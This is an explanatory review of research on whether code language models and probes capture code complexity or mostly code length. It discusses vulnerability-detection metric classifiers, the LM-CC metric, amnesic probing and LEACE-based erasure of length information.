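The metrics classifier did about as well as the best language model. A classifier that used only the number of local variables reached more than 90% of the F1 score obtained with all the metrics, and eight of the metrics each gave more than 75% of that score on their own. Leaving out any one metric made little difference.

One would expect this if most of the metrics partly measured size. The 23 metrics don't include a count of lines or tokens, but they include the number of nodes in the syntax tree, which is a similar measure and was among the strongest single predictors. A classifier given only the token count would have been a useful addition.

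Size could also explain much of the success of Weissberg and colleagues' linear probes, which recovered node counts from UniXcoder with an R² of 0.91. If the number of local variables correlated at 0.9 with the number of nodes, a probe that recovered only the node count, with the same accuracy, would still predict the number of local variables with an R² of about 0.74.

For the test with real edits, the researchers looked up the previous and next commit for each function. A commit is a set of changes saved to a project's history. They applied these changes and recorded how much each metric and each model's prediction changed. They used linear regression to predict the change in each model's output from the changes in all 23 metrics. The metrics explained 42%, 38% and 25% of the variance for the three smaller models and almost none for the two larger ones.

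Weissberg and colleagues interpret the results for the smaller models as showing that these models causally depend on code metrics. They suspect that the larger models rely on other simple features that the metrics miss, because a deeper analysis of the code should have led to better detection.

Commits are interventions on the code, but they don't isolate length. A developer who adds a bounds check adds a condition, perhaps a `return`, and a dozen or more tokens, and may also fix a bug. Any of these could change the prediction. Because the regression uses all the metrics at once, its R² doesn't measure how much of the effect comes from size. Weissberg and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change one metric without changing others. They chose commits because artificial edits might produce code unlike the models' training data.

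That is a reasonable choice, but a researcher could probably learn more about length from their data. They could first predict the changes in output from the change in token count alone, then test how much the other metrics improve the prediction. They could also keep only commits that barely change the token count.

These results do not describe the frontier models of 2026, which find real vulnerabilities in widely used software. The largest models that Weissberg and colleagues fine-tuned had about 7 billion parameters, and every model had to judge each function without seeing the rest of the program. GPT-4o, which they prompted without fine-tuning, had an F1 score of 5.31, barely better than guessing.

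### Does complexity make code harder for a model?

If a model did worse on complex code than on simple code of the same length, the code's structure would affect its performance in some way. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models* by giving DeepSeek-V3 three tasks: repairing 271 faulty programs, translating 535 Python programs into C, and predicting the output of 162 short programs.

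For each metric, the researchers sorted the programs by score and divided them into about ten groups. They then calculated the rank correlation between each group's median metric value and the model's average success rate on that group. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the ordinary correlation, and the second is the partial correlation, which controls for code length. A dash means the result was not significant.

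| Metric | Repair | Translation | Predicting output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | – / – | – / −0.73 | −0.78 / −0.67 |
| Halstead difficulty | −0.97 / −0.93 | −0.90 / −0.70 | – / – |
| Maintainability Index | – / – | – / – | – / −0.72 |
| Cognitive complexity | −0.82 / – | – / – | – / – |

Xie and colleagues conclude that classical metrics show no consistent correlation with the model's performance once length is held constant. Their table supports this, since no metric has a significant partial correlation on all three tasks. The paper also says the correlations systematically disappear under length control, but four are significant before the adjustment and five after it. Only the correlation for cognitive complexity disappears. The text reports it as −0.79 for translation, while the table lists it as −0.82 for repair.

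The method is also too coarse to show that an effect is absent. With ten groups, a rank correlation must be about 0.65 or stronger to be significant, so a result marked with a dash could still be a correlation of −0.6. The significant values may overstate the correlations, because averaging within groups removes most of the scatter. The researchers also repeated each analysis with 9, 10 and 11 groups and reported the strongest significant result.

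Xie and colleagues propose a new metric, LM-CC, which is meant to reflect how difficult code is for a language model. A smaller model, CodeLlama-7B, first reads the program and records how uncertain it is about each token. The program is then split into units wherever this uncertainty is high or a block of code ends, and the units form a hierarchy that follows the nesting. The score is

LM-CC = 0.8 × (sum of branching factors) + 0.2 × (sum of nesting levels)

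where a unit's branching factor is the number of units directly below it. The partial correlations between LM-CC and performance are −0.93 for repair, −0.97 for translation and −0.92 for predicting output. That is more consistent than any older metric, although Halstead difficulty does equally well on repair. However, the researchers chose the weight of 0.8 by comparing results on the same three tasks, so new data might give weaker correlations.

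The paper also argues that LM-CC, unlike cyclomatic complexity, separates nested code from flat code. For *n* conditionals, each with an `else`, LM-CC grows in proportion to *n* if they stand one after another and to *n*² if they are nested. This is correct for large *n*, but the unit counts in the paper's proof give scores of 4n + 0.2 for flat code and 0.2n² + 2.2n + 0.2 for nested code, so nested code scores higher only with more than nine conditionals. With three, flat code scores 12.2 and nested code 8.6. These figures leave out the extra units that high uncertainty creates, but they suggest that for ordinary methods LM-CC may largely reflect the number of units, which tends to rise with length.

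Xie and colleagues had a language model rewrite programs to make them more readable and kept only the rewrites that lowered LM-CC without changing cyclomatic complexity. Success rose from 13.4% to 16.2% on repair, from 42.2% to 46.5% on translation and from 97.8% to 98.3% on predicting output. The samples were small, and the gain on repair amounts to fewer than two of 58 programs. Rewriting the code helped, but the rewrites could also change length and variable names, so lower LM-CC may not be the reason.

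Other results suggest that classical metrics are poor predictors of which programs a model will get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mächtle, Serr and colleagues, 2026) had five models judge whether a given output was correct for a Python program and its input. It then used about 300 features of the code, input and output to predict whether a model's judgement would be right. The average AUC was 0.55 with all the features and 0.63 with the most useful 17 or so for each model. The features selected most often correlated with code length, and the models did slightly worse on longer programs. A fine-tuned UniXcoder that read the code directly reached an AUC of 0.86, so the errors followed predictable patterns that the metrics did not capture.

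*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) also found no consistent tendency for errors to increase with cyclomatic complexity. Of the 94 sets of results that contained both successes and failures, only 12 showed a significant increase, even without adjusting for the number of tests. The paper leaves open whether length or nesting would predict errors better.

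All of these studies measure difficulty, which is only indirect evidence of what a model represents internally. A model that fails on deeply nested code might represent nesting poorly, or it might represent nesting well and fail for another reason. Researchers have to edit a representation to connect it with performance.

### Removing information from a running model

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's vectors and measuring how much worse the model does its usual task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the method, using BERT and English text, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no new probe did better than always guessing the most common class. They then used the edited vectors to predict words with BERT.

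Any damage to the vectors could make predictions worse, so the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. In the experiment below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it predicted that word correctly about 94% of the time before they removed any directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
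|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries quite well, but removing this information from BERT's last layer did not hurt its predictions. Across all six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt predictions. The result applies only to the last layer. In a second experiment, which hid the word BERT had to predict, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers.

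The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers remove the information. Elazar and colleagues' method removed 264 directions for part of speech, about a third of the 768 in BERT's vectors. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property, so the original method provided no evidence that BERT used either. With two other methods, which remove only about one direction per class, removing the property did more damage than removing random directions for all three. Removing part of speech with one of these methods, LEACE, lowered word prediction from 94.1% to 90.2%, while the original method lowered it to 73.0% in the same study.

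### Erasing the length direction

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest linear edit that makes a property unavailable to every linear probe. It works for classes and also for numbers such as length. For a single number, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − c × (L̂ − L̄) / Var(L̂)

Here h is the original vector, c lists the covariance of each entry of h with length, L̂ is the length that the best linear probe predicts from h, and L̄ is the average length. After the edit, no entry correlates with length on the data used to fit the formula, so a linear regression can predict length no better than always guessing the average would.

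With the true length in place of L̂, and its variance in place of Var(L̂), the formula gives the same result as residualization. The advantage of using the prediction is that the edit needs nothing except the vector, so a researcher can apply it inside a running model. The experiment would then have four steps:

1. Fit the edit on the vectors of training methods at one layer.
2. Apply it to new methods and test the original complexity probe, then a newly trained one.
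3. Let the model continue from the edited vectors and measure how well it does a task such as code completion.
4. Repeat the test with other directions removed instead.

If the complexity probe fails after the edit but the model works as well as before, the probe probably relied on length information that the model doesn't need at that layer. If the model gets worse, it probably uses the erased direction for something, but not necessarily to judge complexity. For example, a record of position could help it match brackets.

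The edit has to apply to individual token vectors. Many probes read an average over all tokens, which the researcher computes and the model may never use. Removing length from that average would affect the probe but could not change the model's output.

Editing one layer may not be enough either, because later layers can work out length again from the tokens they attend to. Elazar and colleagues saw this kind of recovery in BERT after they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers. Probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 percentage points lower than usual. Belrose and colleagues therefore edit each layer in turn, starting with the first, and fit each edit on vectors that the earlier edits have already changed.

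They erased part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia, two families of generative models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the average prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no visible effect. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, probably because it also damaged other information.

For length, removing a random direction would be too easy a comparison. Only one direction is removed, and a random one out of 768 will usually carry very little of the variation between vectors, whereas the length direction may carry a lot. A fairer comparison would be to remove a direction that carries about as much variation but is unrelated to length.

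Like residualization, LEACE can leave nonlinear information about length in the vectors, which a model's later layers might still use. Also erasing the logarithm of length and a set of length bands would remove more of this information but change the vectors more.

### When length and complexity share a direction

The correlation between length and complexity creates a further problem for erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two associated properties each have two classes, erasing one either removes all linear information about the other from the vectors or leaves the erased property readable among examples that share the same value of the other.

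Suppose that 80% of long methods and 20% of short ones are complex, and that one entry of the vector is 1 for complex methods and 0 for simple ones. This entry averages 0.8 for long methods and 0.2 for short ones, so it also predicts length. If the vector contains nothing else, erasing length destroys the entry completely. If another entry records length, the eraser can make the two averages equal by subtracting 0.6 from the complexity entry of every long method.

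| Method | Complexity entry before | Complexity entry after |
|---|---|---|
| Short, simple | 0 | 0 |
| Short, complex | 1 | 1 |
| Long, simple | 0 | −0.6 |
| Long, complex | 1 | 0.4 |

Before the edit, this entry was the same for short and long methods of equal complexity. The edit makes it differ between them, so it now encodes length within each class. The edit also moves long complex methods closer to short simple ones, which could lower the probe's score or the model's performance even if neither relied on length.

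He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that removes only the differences in length among examples of the same class. In the example above, it would keep the complexity entry and remove the separate record of length. If the vectors contained only length, removing it would reduce a complexity probe's accuracy to chance. The variant could therefore distinguish a probe that relies on length from one that uses a record of branches, even though length and branching are correlated.

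He and colleagues tested the variant only on images. With chest X-rays, it preserved most of the diagnostic information that ordinary LEACE had removed, and it hid a related property about as well within each diagnosis. An experiment on code would need more than two classes of complexity, or wide classes in which length could still separate the simpler methods from the more complex ones. It would also need to fit the edit on a separate training set of methods, because the edit uses the complexity labels that the probe is supposed to predict.
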